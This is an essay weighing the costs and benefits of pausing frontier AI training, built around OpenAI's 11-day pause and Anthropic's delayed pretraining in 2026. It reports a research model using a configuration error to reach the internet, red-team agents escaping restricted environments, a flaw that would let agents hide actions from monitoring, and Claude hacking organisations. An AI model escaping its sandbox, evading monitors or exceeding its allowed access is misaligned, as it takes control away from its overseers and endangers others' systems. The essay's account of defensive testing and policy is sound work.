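In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October.

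The tests also helped people outside the company. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by popular web software, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Corrected versions of Brotli have since been released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

If the pause had delayed cures that would prevent every death by the full 11 days, 1.9 million more people would have died, and the pause would have had to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.023 percentage points to make up for those deaths. The actual number of deaths was almost certainly far lower, since other companies kept working and OpenAI could still do other research.

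The benefits are harder to measure. The repairs made it harder for a model to escape, but they don't show that future models will be less inclined to try. OpenAI could also have run the tests while training continued, although its models would then have been training behind barriers that other agents knew how to break. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

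Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No specific incident had prompted the decision. In early December it was too soon to know what the delay had achieved. Anthropic could make the result easier to judge by publishing the standard the model had to meet and asking outsiders to check whether it did.

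StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two or three days, because a six-week pause could erase a large part of Anthropic's lead and still hardly affect when patients get new treatments. A commenter on the post says Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. That may matter more than the six weeks, because it could speed up safety research for as long as they stay there.

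Other companies may not follow Anthropic's example. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. A company with less money might find a six-week delay much harder to afford.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI. For example, developers might move to countries with weaker rules or continue in secret. If the rules exempted national security, the work could move to the armed forces, which might be more interested in destructive uses and accept less public oversight. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict.

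A pause improves safety less when work continues elsewhere, but it also delays the benefits less. If a one-year pause in America delayed AI by only a month worldwide, the delay would cause at most 5 million deaths instead of 62 million. The break-even figure would fall to 0.06 percentage points. The pause could still be a mistake, because less careful developers might increase the risk by more than the extra month reduced it.

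Suppose a one-year pause would reduce the risk by 3 percentage points if it went well and increase it by 2 if it backfired. With a 30 per cent chance of backfiring, the expected reduction is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 points, about twice the highest threshold for a one-year delay. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected reduction is 0.5 points, which is enough to justify the pause if AI would prevent half of all deaths but not if it would prevent all of them. How well governments carry out a pause of this length may therefore matter more than how many people would die waiting.

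Another danger is that computing power could build up while training is paused. Suppose the amount available for training doubles every year. If companies stopped training large models for three years but kept buying chips, their next models could use eight times as much computing power as their last ones. People would have no chance to learn from the models in between. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would avoid this by covering hardware and algorithms as well as training, but this broader ban would delay many more benefits.

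A pause could also last too long. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who always balks at cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, they might put it off again. This could happen even if nobody changed their mind, because those in power at any time would probably be neither very old nor very sick, so they would have little personal reason to hurry. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he worries about a single international body with broad powers. A treaty that expired unless governments renewed it would reduce the danger, though a country preparing to cheat could refuse to renew it.

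He also mentions that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarian government. A pause might cause a recession and make people more hostile to each other. It could also leave people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI systems, which more advanced systems might have helped to reduce.

The remaining dangers are political. Badly written rules could create paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer. Campaigners could provoke AI companies into playing down the risks, or attract violent supporters. If a pause came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse a more useful one later. Warnings might lose credibility if governments ignored them and no disaster followed.

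Recent history is some evidence against this last worry. Campaigners called for a pause in 2023 and companies ignored them. Three years later, after the hacking incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted some of the same things. But this is only one case, and the incidents may have persuaded these leaders more than the campaigners did.

### Who should stop

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause. In one, the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. It is also likely to be short. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly of this kind, although neither company is clearly ahead.

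A government could instead impose a moratorium, which could last longer but would increase the risk of bureaucracy and of the work moving to the military. Bostrom thinks a moratorium designed by technical experts would be less likely to become permanent than one produced by a popular movement against AI. He also considers letting companies build advanced AI once they meet safety standards. In theory this could be better than a ban, but the standards would be hard to define precisely. Amodei wants a law of this kind, which would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved too. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he would rather slow progress by capping the computing power used for AI research.

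The third kind is an international agreement to stop. If inspectors could verify it, fewer developers could escape the rules, and a military exemption would be less of a problem. But if it worked everywhere, nobody could continue the research, so the danger of a permanent ban would be greatest. Bostrom also describes a more limited version, in which America and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

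### The case for pausing

That limited agreement is probably the best version of a pause, provided it comes late. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can observe these problems directly. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and OpenAI found ways out of its restricted environments in less than two weeks. Both discoveries suggest that companies can learn a lot about their existing models if they take the time to study them.

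Companies may also follow each other's example. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees, like the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Altman soon made a similar promise. Amodei says companies often copy a rival's good practices when job candidates cite those practices as their reason for turning down an offer. If evaluators can confirm that each company has slowed down, the others have less to fear from doing the same. Governments have also taken small steps in this direction. America has begun to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

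In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed by Anthropic's example. He argues that the company's strategy works best if it stays in the lead, and that its lead encourages rivals to develop more powerful systems as well as to adopt better safety practices. He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right, companies could copy all of Anthropic's precautions and still not be safe enough.

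### Frontier systems and medical tools

The harm done by a slowdown also depends on which AI systems it covers. Suppose specialised medical tools and more powerful general models would each prevent 10 million deaths a year, but only the general models could cause extinction. Delaying the general models for a year would lose 10 million lives, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.12 percentage points. Delaying the medical tools as well would lose another 10 million lives without reducing that risk.

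Exempting the medical tools would also make it easier to wait for the general models, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Bostrom, however, expects clinical trials to keep death rates from falling quickly. Specialised tools such as the drug-discovery program MegaSyn can also be dangerous, so the medical tools shouldn't be exempt from every safety rule.

Some policies would affect both kinds of AI. Bostrom mentions taxes on data centres, limits on chip exports, and employment laws that make it harder to replace workers. These would probably slow AI progress in general, including its medical uses, even if governments adopted them for other reasons. A ban on research into better algorithms would have a similar problem, because the same algorithms can improve both a chatbot and a cancer-screening program.

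The measures proposed in 2026 also differ in how they affect patients. During Amodei's waiting period, a company can't use a new model to build its successor, but the rule doesn't stop doctors and scientists from using it. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, so medical researchers outside the company couldn't use it. If the main danger is that AI will improve itself faster than people can control it, a waiting period deals with that danger with less harm to patients. If the danger is that a customer will use the model to make a weapon, or that the model will act on its own once released, the company has to withhold the model or limit what it can do, and some medical research will have to wait.
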